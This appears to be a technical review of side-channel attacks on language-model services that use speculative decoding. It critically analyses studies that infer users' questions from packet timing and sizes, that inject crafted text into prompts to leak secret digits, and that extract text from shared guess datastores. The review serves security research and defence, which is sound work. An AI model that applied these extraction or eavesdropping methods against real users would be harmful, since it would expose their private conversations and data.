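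Choosing the right question from 50 is much harder than choosing between two. Suppose a classifier scores an answer against every question on the list, and the correct question scores higher than any given alternative 94.7 per cent of the time, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5 attack. The classifier identifies the question only if the correct one scores higher than all 49 alternatives. If these comparisons were independent, that would happen 0.947^49 of the time, or about 7 per cent.

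The comparisons are not fully independent, because an unusually clear answer makes every comparison easier. If all the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the success rate is about 50 per cent. A classifier that is excellent at choosing between two questions could therefore pick the right one from a list of 50 only 7 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on how its errors are related.

Carlini and Nasr also had more training data per prompt, with 250 recordings of each for GPT-3.5, while Wei and colleagues had 30 of each question. A noisy signal such as timing benefits more from repeated measurements than a clean one does. The prompts differed too, since a list of random numbers differs from an ordered one far more than an answer about mumps differs from one about measles.

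This means the 2024 timing results and the EAGLE experiment can both be right, but it doesn't explain why packet size did better than timing on the same 50 questions with the same number of traces.

### Later comparisons of the two signals

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared packet size and timing on a much larger set of recordings. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models and repeated every prompt 100 times. They trained a random forest on different groups of features to see what each revealed.

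Packet size was more accurate than timing for identifying the model (87.8 per cent against 66.5 per cent), but timing was more accurate for identifying the kind of prompt, such as summarising or code generation (55.4 per cent against 49.1 per cent). Guessing the kind of prompt would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. The prompt figures use only the traffic from the model to the user, and the classifier had never seen the test prompts.

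Using all the response features raised accuracy in identifying the kind of prompt to 67.4 per cent. Removing the size features lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and removing the timing features lowered it by 7.3, so each signal contained information that the other lacked.

Timing looks more useful in these results than it would in a long-distance attack, because Pouryousef and colleagues captured the packets right next to the client, on their own equipment, where there was little network delay. They also did not compare servers with and without speculative decoding, so the benchmark measures what traffic reveals in general and cannot isolate what speculative decoding adds.

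An eavesdropper can use both signals together, because every recorded packet has a size and an arrival time. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) treat variations in both as a single leak from optimisations such as speculative decoding. When McDonald and Bar Or trained a neural network to detect one sensitive topic in traffic from Claude 3 Haiku, its detection score was about 80 per cent with either signal alone and 91 per cent with both.

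## Whether the traces reveal the question or only the answer's wording

A classifier may pick the right question from a list because the traces reflect what the answer means, in which case two differently worded answers about mumps would leave similar traces. The traces may instead reflect only the wording, so that the classifier succeeds because it was trained on nearly the same text. The difference matters to an attacker, who can list the illnesses people ask about far more easily than the exact sentences they will type.

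Wei and colleagues designed Experiment 2 to test whether the traces depend on "structural patterns" or "deeper semantic meanings" in the response.

### Fifty questions with the same opening

All 50 questions in Experiment 2 begin "What are the symptoms of". As in Experiment 1, the victim asks them in the exact words the attacker trained on. The argument for meaning has four steps:

1. The questions share one structure, so structure can't tell them apart.
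2. At temperature 0.3, the attack still identifies the right question 90.8 per cent of the time for lookahead decoding, 95.2 per cent for BiLD and 99.6 per cent for REST.
3. The traces must therefore differ because of something other than the structure of the question.
4. That something is the meaning of the answer, such as which disease it describes.

The fourth step does not follow, because the wording of the answers changes along with their meaning. An answer about scarlet fever mentions a rash and a sore throat, while one about cataracts mentions blurred vision. These words differ in length and in how easy they are to guess. A program that only matched new traces to recorded ones would do just as well as one that detected meaning.

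Experiment 1 had already given the third step fairly strong support. Its 50 questions follow six patterns, asking about causes, symptoms, outlook, risk, urgent care or the number of children affected. A classifier that recognised only the pattern would have to guess among the questions sharing it, and would be right 12 per cent of the time. The attack was far more accurate than that with every method.

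Wei and colleagues conclude that structure does not matter as long as the answers differ, which is compatible with either explanation. But when they introduce Experiment 3, they assume that the traces reflect meaning.

### The same questions in other words

In Experiment 3, the attacker trains on the questions from Experiment 1, but the victim asks paraphrases written by ChatGPT. For example, "What causes Corns & calluses?" becomes "Why do corns and calluses form?" The table compares the two experiments, with 30 training traces per question. Random guessing would score 2 per cent.

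| Method | Same wording, temperature 0.3 | Paraphrased, 0.3 | Paraphrased, 0.6 | Paraphrased, 0.8 | Paraphrased, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead decoding | 91.6% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 18.8% | 19.6% |
| REST | 100% | 35.2% | 42% | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| BiLD | 74.4% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 20% | 16.4% |

The traces do not seem to depend mainly on meaning, because paraphrasing greatly reduced the attack's accuracy. For lookahead decoding at temperature 0.3, the attack correctly identified 229 of 250 test traces before paraphrasing and 42 after. It kept about a sixth of its above-chance accuracy for lookahead decoding, a fifth for BiLD and a third for REST.

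The accuracy that remains is well above chance, but it could still come from the answer's wording. All 50 paraphrases keep the name of the condition, which the answer will usually repeat. Some barely change the question, and the one about scarlet fever only adds the word "common". The answer to such a paraphrase may hardly change either.

Other paraphrases change the meaning of the question. For example, "When to seek urgent medical care when I have Liver spots?" becomes "When should liver spots be evaluated by a doctor?", which drops the urgency. A classifier that missed this question may have been responding to that change. Reporting accuracy for each question would help show how much these cases matter.

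Extra recordings of the original wording hardly improved accuracy in Experiment 3. At temperature 0.8, increasing the training traces per question from 5 to 30 raised accuracy for lookahead decoding only from 15.2 to 18.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 33.2 to 70.8 per cent in Experiment 2. Repeating one phrasing lets the classifier learn how the answer to that phrasing varies, but not what answers to different phrasings have in common.

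An attacker could record many phrasings of the same question. McDonald and Bar Or used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and trained their classifiers on 80 of them. The classifiers then had to pick out the other 20 from unrelated questions. For 17 of the 28 commercial models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that accounts for both missed targets and false alarms.

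An attacker can therefore recognise a topic in a phrasing they have never recorded. However, the task was yes-or-no, and the classifiers used all the traffic's features, whether or not the service used speculative decoding. The answers to "Is it illegal to engage in money laundering?" and "Is money laundering a crime?" probably begin similarly, too. The result shows that training on varied phrasings works, but not that traces carry meaning independently of wording.

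The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues is a harder test because its prompts share only their general type. They attribute their classifier's success on unseen prompts to the structure of the responses and the way the model generates them. The classifier most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, mislabelling about 15 per cent of each as the other. Both tasks produce multi-step answers with a similar structure, so in this case the classifier seems to have learned the form of an answer more than its subject.

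### Why paraphrases might be easier at high temperature

Wei and colleagues report that accuracy rises moderately with temperature in Experiment 3, whereas accuracy for lookahead decoding and BiLD falls with temperature in the first two experiments. They attribute the rise to overfitting at low temperatures, where the recorded answers to a question are nearly identical and the classifier learns accidental details of that text. At higher temperatures the answers vary, so the classifier has to rely on what they share.

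The evidence that accuracy rises with temperature is weak. Between temperatures 0.3 and 1.0, the attack on lookahead decoding identified 7 more traces correctly out of 250, while the attack on BiLD identified 2 fewer. Only the attack on REST changed much, from 88 correct traces to 108. That increase is a little under two standard errors even if all the traces are independent, and the five traces from each question probably are not.

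If the explanation is right, it also counts against the claim about meaning, because the classifier would mostly be learning the details of particular answers at temperature 0.3. Lookahead decoding and BiLD gave their best results in Experiments 1 and 2 at that temperature.

A higher temperature also makes the victim's answer less predictable, which should reduce accuracy. The two effects may largely cancel out. Training at one temperature and testing at another would separate them.

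### Training on other diseases

In a further test, the attacker doesn't know the victim's questions even approximately. The attacker trains on 50 questions that ChatGPT supplied about the symptoms of common diseases, and the victim asks the questions from Experiment 1. Most of the victim's questions have no exact match on the attacker's list, so Wei and colleagues count a guess as correct if the guessed disease shares symptoms with the one in the victim's question. They used a language model to decide which pairs of diseases overlap.

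By this measure, accuracy was 23 to 25 per cent for both lookahead decoding and BiLD, and 35 to 36 per cent for REST. Accuracy hardly changed between temperatures 0.3 and 0.8. Choosing a training disease at random scored 6 per cent. The paper's introduction instead compares these results with 2 per cent, the chance of picking one correct question out of 50, which makes the attack look better than it was.

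The results suggest that something in the traces carries over from one set of questions to another. How much the attacker learns from a correct guess depends on what counts as an overlap. For instance, two very different illnesses can both cause fatigue, so an overlap in that symptom may not reveal which illness the question was about.

Medical researchers have used different criteria for linking two diseases. *The multiplex network of human diseases* links two diseases if they share a symptom, which gives 5,005 links among 779 diseases, or about 1.7 per cent of possible pairs. *Conserved Disease Modules Extracted From Multilayer Heterogeneous Disease and Gene Networks* uses a weighted similarity score and discards the weaker links, which leaves 133,106 links among 1,596 diseases, or about 10 per cent. The two studies also use different data, but the range shows how much a score based on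 overlap can depend on its definition.

The 6 per cent baseline may also be too low. Three or four of the training diseases each overlap with five or six test diseases. A classifier that always guessed the same one of those training diseases would score 10 to 12 per cent without learning anything from the traffic. Shuffling the classifier's own guesses among the test traces would give a fairer baseline, because it would preserve any bias towards such diseases. The reported accuracies are still at least about twice 12 per cent.

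The two lists also overlap more than they should for this test. Both include the question "What are the symptoms of Common cold?", word for word, and both cover stroke, depression, diabetes, heart failure, coronary disease, ringworm and athlete's foot under the same or similar names. These eight conditions make up 16 per cent of the test questions, and the classifier may have recognised some of them from words that recur in the answers.

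Under this scoring, even a perfect classifier could not reach 100 per cent, because some test diseases share no symptoms with any disease on the attacker's list.

Forty of the 50 test questions ask about something other than symptoms. If the victim asks about the outlook for a heart murmur and the classifier guesses heart failure, the guess may count as correct because both conditions can cause breathlessness. The attacker would learn that the question might concern the heart, but not which condition the person asked about or what they wanted to know about it.

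### Two questions with the same answer

None of these experiments keeps the answer fixed while changing the question. Suppose a chatbot gives the same reply to a question about warts and one about liver spots, "See a doctor if it bleeds, grows or changes colour." If traces depended only on the answer's wording, an attacker could not tell from the trace which question the user had asked.

REST's traces reveal little beyond the answer's wording, because the search that He and colleagues designed looks back no more than 16 tokens. At the start of the reply, those tokens may include the end of the question. After that, the guesses depend only on the answer and the datastore, so two identical answers give the same counts from then on if their iterations begin at the same places.

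A draft model's guesses can depend on the question as well as the answer's wording because, as Carlini and Nasr note, the draft model receives the same prompt as the target model. It might predict "bleeds" after the question about warts but "darkens" after the one about liver spots. Its guess would then succeed in one case and fail in the other, although the user receives the same words. BiLD and EAGLE could both leak information about the question in this way.

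Traces from lookahead decoding could also reveal something about the question, because the target model has read it before producing the rough attempts that become guesses. However, the random starting tokens in Fu and colleagues' design would add noise to the comparison.

Yuan and colleagues use a precise test for this kind of leak in their work on private documents. They ask whether the messages sent during generation reveal anything about the document to someone who already has the answer. Applied to speculation traces, the condition for no extra leak is

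I(question; trace | answer) = 0

The left side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the question once the answer is known. If the warts and liver-spot questions are equally likely and get identical answers but always leave different traces, the value is one bit, which is enough to identify the question. If the traces are also the same, the value is zero.

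Yuan and colleagues prove that a cloud provider who reads the drafts can learn a private document completely, even when the answer is independent of the document. An eavesdropper who can only count successful guesses usually learns much less, but we can still test whether the count reveals anything that the answer doesn't.

A researcher could measure how much the traces reveal about the question, beyond the answer's wording, by forcing the model to give the same answer to different questions and comparing the traces. Without that test, it is unclear whether the draft model's access to the question contributed to the attacks' published accuracies.

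### One question with two answers

Suppose a question about hives has two equally likely answers, one that begins with a description of the rash and one that begins with advice on when to call an ambulance. Their traces may have nothing in common, but a random forest can still learn to connect both with the question if the attacker has recorded both. High accuracy in Experiments 1 and 2 is therefore possible even if a question's traces share no feature that reflects its meaning.

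The Gaussian mixture model that Wei and colleagues tried is less suited to a question with two different traces, because its average for that question would lie between them and might resemble neither.

Recording every likely answer becomes harder as their number grows. If a question has m equally likely answers and the attacker records it n times, the chance that the victim receives an answer the attacker has never recorded is

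(1 − 1/m)^n

If a prompt's possible answers are equally likely, the chance that a new answer appears in none of 30 recordings is negligible for two possible answers, about 4 per cent for ten and 74 per cent for a hundred. With only five recordings, it is 59 per cent for ten. Real answers are not equally likely and often share passages, so an answer that was never recorded may still be recognisable. But the calculation helps explain why a higher temperature usually weakens the attack and why more recordings can help.

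Paraphrasing a question can change which answers are likely. If the original question about hives nearly always produced the description of the rash, and the paraphrase nearly always produced the advice about ambulances, 30 recordings of the original would do little to help identify the paraphrase. This could explain some of the failures in Experiment 3 even if the attack works purely by matching wording.

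### An answer in which every guess succeeds

If every guess in an answer succeeds, the trace with four draft tokens is 5, 5, 5 and so on, which reveals only the answer's approximate length. Wei and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat Letter 'A' 60 times" to approach this case. A request for the letter B could produce exactly the same trace.

Packet sizes would not help to tell A from B either, since both letters take up one byte.

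The token counts identify an answer only when some guesses succeed and others fail. If every guess fails, for example, every iteration yields one token. If each iteration is independently a hit or a miss, its count carries about 0.92 bits when a third are hits, 0.29 bits when 95 per cent are hits, and none when all are. A better draft model may therefore leak less through its counts, which is another reason to doubt that the attack's accuracy on REST comes simply from REST's higher rate of correct guesses.

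Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov (2020), in *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation*, found a similar limit in the earlier attack on text prediction. A series of candidate counts identified a text only if the counts varied enough. Between 42 and 78 per cent of the sequences met this condition, depending on the forum the text came from.

Their fingerprint identifies a specific text rather than its meaning. They considered two texts similar only if the same 50 words appeared at the same position in both, and found that any other text had a clearly different series. A paraphrase would therefore normally count as a different text. Speculation traces are coarser, but the large fall in accuracy in Experiment 3 is consistent with those traces also depending on wording.

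### From the trace to a fact about the user

The evidence is strongest for inferring an answer from a trace. An attacker who has recorded the same answer or a close variant can often recognise it from the trace alone. The attacker can then look up the words in the recordings, since the trace does not reveal them.

Inferring the question from the answer requires more assumptions. This inference works well in Experiments 1 and 2 because each question on the list concerns a different condition and the victim uses the recorded wording. With one paraphrase of each question, the attack was right only about 16 to 43 per cent of the time. An attacker who only wants the topic needs less precision, since any answer about mumps points to a question about mumps.

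The packet carrying the question also gives the eavesdropper a direct clue, the question's approximate length, which Wei and colleagues' attack ignores. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the type of prompt from the request traffic alone 51.7 per cent of the time, about three times the rate for guessing. They succeeded mainly because some types had much longer prompts, so request traffic would help less in distinguishing between short medical questions on a list.

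The least secure inference is from the question to a fact about the user. Wei and colleagues say that the attack could reveal "a disease the patient has", but the experiments had no patients. In Experiment 1, 22 of the 50 questions are worded as if the user has the condition, such as one about when to seek urgent care "when I have Hives". Others are general, such as one about how many children have autism. A parent, a student or a worried but healthy person could ask any of them.

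Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who ask a chatbot about diabetes have it, and that the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time when it picks the diabetes question. An attacker who then concludes that the user has diabetes would be right only about 27 per cent of the time, plus the few cases in which the user asked a different question but has diabetes. Similarly, a person who asks the insurance chatbot about home insurance may only be thinking of buying a house.

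For some topics, the question alone is sensitive. McDonald and Bar Or worry particularly about people in restrictive environments, where just discussing a subject can be dangerous. An eavesdropper looking for political dissent would need to know only that someone asked about a protest, not why.

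## What an attacker who writes the prompts can learn

Unlike an eavesdropper, an attacker who writes part of the model's input can choose text that makes the success of the guesses depend on a particular secret. Researchers have studied two such attackers. One adds text to another person's prompt and sees only the timing of the encrypted reply. The other is an ordinary user who reads the answers, counts the tokens in each iteration, and wants to learn what the operator uses to make the guesses.

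### Getting text into someone else's prompt

Carlini and Nasr imagine a dishonest company that offers a research tool built on another company's model. The dishonest company writes the template that the tool wraps around each user's question. It can't see the question, but it can see when the packets of the reply arrive. Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database and infers hidden data from small differences in how it responds.

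The scenario is a little strained, because a company that writes the tool could usually make it send the user's question directly to the company. An attacker could more naturally plant text that an application reads on the user's behalf. Jones and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that plants a string in an article, which a summarising service later processes. They were studying attacks that slow a model down, but a planted string could also end up in the same prompt as someone's private notes. To learn anything about the notes, the attacker would still have to observe the traffic, and the notes would have to pass through the model many times.

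### One question out of 1,000

Carlini and Nasr's first active attack makes the victim's device send the same private question repeatedly, each time with a different added instruction, such as to answer briefly or to talk like a pirate. They used 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and 100 instructions. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker sends the model all 100,000 combinations and records the delays between packets for the first 100 tokens of each answer.
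2. The attacker trains a separate classifier for each instruction, which predicts the question from the delays.
3. The attacker makes the victim's device send the unknown question with each of the 100 instructions, and combines the 100 predictions.

The attack identified the question perfectly for all five speed-up methods they tested. Twenty instructions were enough when they ignored network delays.

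Timing was far less accurate in the EAGLE experiment, identifying the right question out of 50 only 14.4 per cent of the time, but the attacker saw only one answer. Picking one question out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so each of 100 answers needs to supply only a tenth of a bit. Suppose the right question scores higher than any given wrong one 70 per cent of the time on a single answer. If the scores follow bell curves and the errors are independent, adding up 100 answers leaves less than one chance in 10,000 that any wrong question scores higher. With 20 answers, nine or ten wrong questions would still score higher on average, so each answer in the test without network delays must have carried a clearer signal than this.

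To reach this accuracy, the attacker first collects 100,000 recordings, compared with at most 1,500 in Wei and colleagues' main experiments. The recordings cover only questions that the attacker has listed in advance.

### Questions that the draft model gets wrong

For secrets such as phone or card numbers, which won't be on a list of 1,000 questions, Carlini and Nasr used the delay before the second token of the reply.

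The first token always takes a full iteration. The second follows almost at once if the target model accepts the draft model's first guess, and otherwise waits for another iteration. With five draft tokens and the speeds that Chen and colleagues measured for Chinchilla, that wait would be about 23 milliseconds.

The attacker adds a yes-or-no question about the secret, such as whether a secret number begins with 7. The attacker words the question so that the target model answers it correctly but the draft model always answers "no".

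| Digit the attacker asks about | Draft model's guess | Target model's answer | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | No | Follows at once |
| 7 | No | Yes | Waits for another iteration |

The attacker can therefore infer the target model's answer from the delay without being able to read it. Carlini and Nasr call the difference between the two models a capability gap.

A plainly worded question hardly worked, because the draft model could answer it too. The delay gave the right answer 56.2 per cent of the time. Carlini and Nasr then asked GPT-4o to rephrase the question, measured how well each version worked, and repeated the process with the best ones. Ten rounds produced 910 versions, took less than an hour on one graphics processor, and cost about 20 cents for GPT-4o. The best version, which was harder to parse, raised the success rate to 97.2 per cent. The target model had 7 billion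 parameters, and the paper gives both 1.5 and 2 billion for the draft model. With a 70-billion-parameter target model and a 7-billion-parameter draft model, the success rate reached 99.3 per cent.

These rates presumably come from tests in which the correct answer was "yes" half the time, as in Carlini and Nasr's formal definition. An attacker who asked about a random digit would be right about eight times in nine just by always guessing "no".

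The attacker can try each possible first digit, then move on to the second. A 16-digit card number would take at most 160 questions, although there are 10^16 possible numbers. But if each answer is right 97.2 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all 160 would be right only about 1 per cent of the time. At 99.3 per cent accuracy, they would all be right about a third of the time. Carlini and Nasr suggest using this method to narrow the secret down to a few thousand possibilities, then finishing with the repeated-query attack.

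Their abstract mentions phone numbers and credit card numbers, but the secrets in the experiment were numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the success rates are for the first digit only. They give no success rate for recovering a complete number. A question about the ninth digit of a card number might be too hard for both the target model and the draft model, and then the delay would reveal nothing.

Carlini and Nasr scored each wording they tried by running both models on 1,000 numbers, for 910,000 tests in all. An outside attacker might not have copies of the models, and would then have to time that many requests to the service or settle for a rougher search.

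The capability-gap attack was tested only on speculative decoding with a separate small draft model. EAGLE's draft network reads the target model's internal state, which may already contain the right answer, so the gap could be smaller with EAGLE.

### Why gradient search failed

An attacker with full access to both the target and draft models could try to calculate the best text to add. Carlini and Nasr tried this with GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Response time has no usable gradient, so they maximised the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to an answer such as "yes".

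When the victim's prompt was one of a small, known set, the search found a suitable string in under 100 steps and less than half an hour. For large sets of possible secrets, it never found a string that worked reliably. This surprised Carlini and Nasr, because they had already used rephrased questions to prove that such strings exist.

Jones and colleagues have since used a similar search to find 20-token strings that make guesses fail. They optimised each string on only 12 prompts, and it still worked on new prompts for the same task. But their goal was easier than revealing a secret, because their strings only had to make guesses fail whatever the prompt contained, while a string that reveals a secret has to make them fail for one value of the secret and succeed for the others.

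### Copying text out of REST's datastore

An ordinary user can tell from the pieces of their own streamed answer which tokens arrived together, without access to anyone else's traffic. Wei and colleagues used this information to extract text from the datastore that REST searches for draft tokens.

REST can only guess text that follows a match in its datastore, so every run of correct guesses must appear there. In the earlier example about the invented drug Zolvane, one iteration produced "glass of water. Take". The user can conclude that the datastore contains "glass of water." right after "full". The final token, "Take", came from the target model, so the user can't conclude anything about the datastore from it.

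Wei and colleagues tried three ways of prompting the model to produce text that might match. The table shows how many different sequences each one extracted, averaged over three runs.

| What the user asked for | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs using common English words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Text that extends sequences already extracted | 35,000 | 200,000 |

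Wei and colleagues put the extraction rate at more than 25 tokens per second. Random paragraphs soon yielded little that was new, and the rate fell by more than two-thirds after the first 20 minutes. Most of the improvement came from asking for common words. Wei and colleagues say the third strategy shows how feedback amplifies the leak, but its lead over asking for common words shrank from 13 per cent at 20 minutes to 5 per cent at three hours.

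The datastore in this test was ShareGPT, a public collection of 120,000 conversations with ChatGPT, so the attack exposed nothing confidential. It showed that a user can extract many sequences, but their number is a poor measure of the danger to a private datastore. Many of the 200,000 sequences were probably stock phrases found in any large collection of English. No run of guesses can be longer than ten tokens, and Wei and colleagues do not report how many sequences included names, addresses or other details that would be sensitive in a private collection.

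The attack also reveals a sequence only if the target model writes it. The target model, Vicuna, was trained on ShareGPT conversations, so it probably produced phrases from the datastore more readily than an unrelated model would. A hospital's datastore might hold a patient's name next to a diagnosis, but a model that has never seen the record is unlikely to write the two together by chance. A user who already suspects the connection could test it more easily by asking the model to repeat a sentence that states it and seeing whether the guesses succeed. Wei and colleagues did not test this.

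### Datastores built from other users' answers

Some current software builds its store of guesses from users' traffic. In *SuffixDecoding*, Oliaro, Jia and colleagues (2024) describe a method that saves the model's earlier answers and searches them for matches. They estimate that a typical server has enough memory for about a month of generated text. Snowflake, the data company where several of them work, promotes the method for commercial use in *SuffixDecoding at Production Scale with Arctic Inference and vLLM*.

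The vLLM serving software now includes a version of it. According to vLLM's *Suffix Decoding* documentation, the store keeps the latest million tokens of finished responses by default, or about 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. Any request can draw guesses from any other user's answers. The documentation notes that the number of accepted guesses "shows in decode speed" and explains how operators can turn the store off where requests must not influence each other. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Speculative Decoding*, n-gram copying can similarly use either one pool for all requests or a separate pool for each.

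Operators have been more careful with prompt caches, the target of Song and colleagues' attack. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report that commercial services restrict these caches to one organisation, workspace or account. To guard against timing attacks, vLLM lets an operator separate users by adding a secret value, called a salt, to each request. The salt does not affect the store of past answers used in speculative decoding, so an operator who relied on it to keep customers apart would still be sharing their answers.

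Extracting text from vLLM's store would be harder than from REST's, because vLLM can also guess correctly by copying from the user's own prompt and answer, or by filling the draft with repeats of the last token when it finds no match. The attacker would have to rule out both explanations before concluding that a run of correct guesses came from someone else's text. Wei and colleagues tested extraction only on REST.

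They advise using only public data for speculation and anonymising any personal details. This would protect customers but sacrifice much of the speed that makes these stores attractive. Oliaro and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 5.3 times on repetitive work by software agents, partly from reusing earlier answers. Anonymising is also less reliable than excluding private data, because a passage of unreleased source code can be confidential without naming anyone. Using a separate pool for each request avoids the problem and still lets the software copy from the user's own text.

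### Recovering lookahead decoding's settings

Lookahead decoding has no datastore to steal, but a user can work out two of its settings: N, the length of the token sequences it saves, and G, the number of sequences it keeps for each starting token. Wei and colleagues regard these settings as a company's intellectual property.

To find N, the attacker asks the model to write the letter A 60 times, because nearly every guess in that answer succeeds. The longest burst shows the maximum number of tokens per iteration. With N set to 4, 5 and 6, Wei and colleagues saw longest bursts of 3, 4 and 5 tokens, so N is the longest burst plus one. The target model's extra token would normally make each burst one token longer, so an attacker would need to know how the software counts, or the estimate of N could be off by one.

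To find G, the user asks the model to keep repeating several sentences that begin with "I run" and continue differently. Suppose G is 3. With three sentences, the cache has room for every continuation of "run", and the guesses succeed. With four, saving the fourth continuation pushes out the first, which is the next one needed. Saving the first again pushes out the second, and so on, so the guess after "run" fails every time. In Wei and colleagues' test, the guesses began to fail regularly at four sentences, which correctly indicated that G was 3.

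Fu and colleagues have published recommended settings, so the settings of a company that follows them are hardly secret. Knowing the settings could still help an eavesdropper who has a copy of the target model. The eavesdropper could run the same system privately and record training traces there, without sending the real service hundreds of repetitive questions.

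## How far the attacks reach outside the laboratory

To identify a question from its trace, an attacker needs recordings of that question, made under conditions that still hold when the victim asks it. Wei and colleagues' main experiments met both requirements, because the attacker trained on all 50 questions and the victim used the same system. On a public service, people can ask about anything, and the operator can change the system at any time.

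Other researchers have since attacked commercial services with far more varied questions. Most of their attacks combine the leak from speculative decoding with other leaks, so high accuracy doesn't prove that speculative decoding revealed the question.

### Closed-world tests and rare conversations

In a closed-world test, every query belongs to one of the classes the attacker trained on. Wei and colleagues' classifier matches every query to one of 50 medical questions, and would do so even if a user asked how to renew a passport. The test is fair for the scenario they describe, a chatbot that answers only a fixed list of questions, but not for a general chatbot.

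On a general chatbot, most conversations have nothing to do with the attacker's topic, so even at a low false-alarm rate, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, and the classifier flags 98 per cent of those conversations and 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million conversations, it correctly flags 98 of the 100 about the topic and wrongly flags 9,999 of the rest. Only about 1 per cent of its 10,097 alarms are correct.

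In general, if b is the share of conversations on the topic, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

About half of the same classifier's flags would be correct if one conversation in 100 were on the topic, and two-thirds would be correct if one in 50 were. If one in 10,000 were, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent for half of its flags to be correct.

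The EAGLE attack, which identified 77.6 per cent of questions at best, would do even worse on general traffic. Suppose again that one conversation in 10,000 is the question about mumps, and that the classifier spreads all unrelated conversations evenly over its 50 questions. The classifier then labels 2 per cent of the unrelated traffic as mumps, and that label is right about 0.4 per cent of the time. An attacker could ignore low-confidence predictions, but Wei and colleagues report no test in which the classifier could leave a conversation unlabelled.

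### One topic among thousands of questions

McDonald and Bar Or designed Whisper Leak to detect a single topic in mixed traffic. They sent each of the 28 models their 100 phrasings of the money-laundering question, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They set the temperature to 1.0 so that the answers would vary. They then projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic.

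In the projection, every alarm is correct for 17 of the models if the attacker accepts catching only 20 per cent of the target conversations. If the attacker catches half, every alarm is still correct for eight of them, but only 10.5 per cent of alarms are correct for four others.

The sudden fall shows how little data supports the projection. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, would produce the figure of 10.5 per cent. A projection of 100 per cent therefore appears to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of that size. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.13 per cent. At that rate, if an attacker caught 20 per cent of the targets, only 1.5 per cent of the attacker's alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections extrapolate from the test set and recommend reading them conservatively.

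They also write that 17 models scored above 98 per cent on their summary score, which they calculated without the 10,000-to-1 imbalance. Their results table has only 13 models at 98 per cent or more, and another four between 97 and 98. At the low end, Amazon's two Nova models scored 71 and 78 per cent. For those two, the projection is that only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct, even if the attacker settled for catching 5 per cent of the targets.

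McDonald and Bar Or do not identify which of the 28 services used speculative decoding or try to isolate its effect. Their results suggest that it mattered little for the most exposed models. Fifteen of these 17 models sent about one token per network event, so any speculation would have shown up in the timing. The best classifier for each of these models scored between 60 and 79 per cent using timing alone, where guessing would score roughly 50, and at least 97 per cent using packet size alone. Token lengths therefore probably account for most of the leak.

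Temperature also had much less effect than in the fingerprinting experiments. McDonald and Bar Or varied it from 0 to 1 on GPT-4o and found no statistically significant change, whereas the accuracy of the EAGLE attack fell by more than two-thirds between 0.3 and 1.0. Their classifier was likely less sensitive to temperature because it was trained on many phrasings and answers, so it did not depend on the model repeating its answers.

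### Trying to tell which tokens were sped up

In February 2025, Soleimani and colleagues published an attack that targets speculation more directly. It uses the encrypted packets to estimate each token's size and to label each token as produced with or without an optimisation such as speculative decoding. A classifier then predicts a private attribute of the conversation. In medical and financial applications, the attack was right 71 to 92 per cent of the time on a vLLM server and 50 to 90 per cent on ChatGPT.

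These accuracies combine the two kinds of information, so we can't tell from them how much the speculation labels contributed. Researchers can switch speculation on in vLLM and check the labels against what the server did, but on ChatGPT they can only infer that a burst of tokens came from speculation. The lower end of the range is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of possible answers, since 50 per cent is no better than chance for a yes-or-no attribute but would be a strong result for one with ten values.

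Soleimani and colleagues define security formally in terms of indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. Roughly, a service is secure if an eavesdropper cannot tell from the traffic which of two possible messages the user sent. They use their attack to prove that real services fail this standard. Under Carlini and Nasr's definition, 51 per cent accuracy counts as a leak. Failing either standard shows that information escapes, but not that an attacker could find one conversation among thousands.

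### Token counts on live services

*NetEcho* (October 2025) comes closer to isolating the guesses because it tested token counts separately from character lengths. The researchers collected between 5,000 and 10,000 conversations from each service and sorted them into ten topics, so picking a topic at random would be right 10 per cent of the time. The medical prompts described a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. The legal prompts contained clauses from real contracts.

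The table gives the share of topics identified correctly. In the vLLM rows, n is the speculation length, which limits how many tokens can arrive together.

| Service | Speculation | Counts only, medical | Counts only, legal | With lengths, medical | With lengths, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek website | Multi-token prediction | 73.3% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek API | Multi-token prediction | 72.6% | 53.8% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
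| GPT-4o API | Unknown | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Website built on GPT | Unknown | 11.2% | 10.5% | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| vLLM, n = 6 | On | 77.7% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| vLLM, n = 3 | On | 76.5% | 60.9% | 87.4% | 85.6% |

The DeepSeek results are the best evidence so far that speculation leaks information from a large commercial service. DeepSeek's packets mostly held one, two or three tokens, which fits the multi-token prediction the company describes in its technical report. According to *NetEcho*, the counts revealed the layout of the answer, because groups of three tokens often contained a line break, a number and a full stop, the start of an item in a numbered list.

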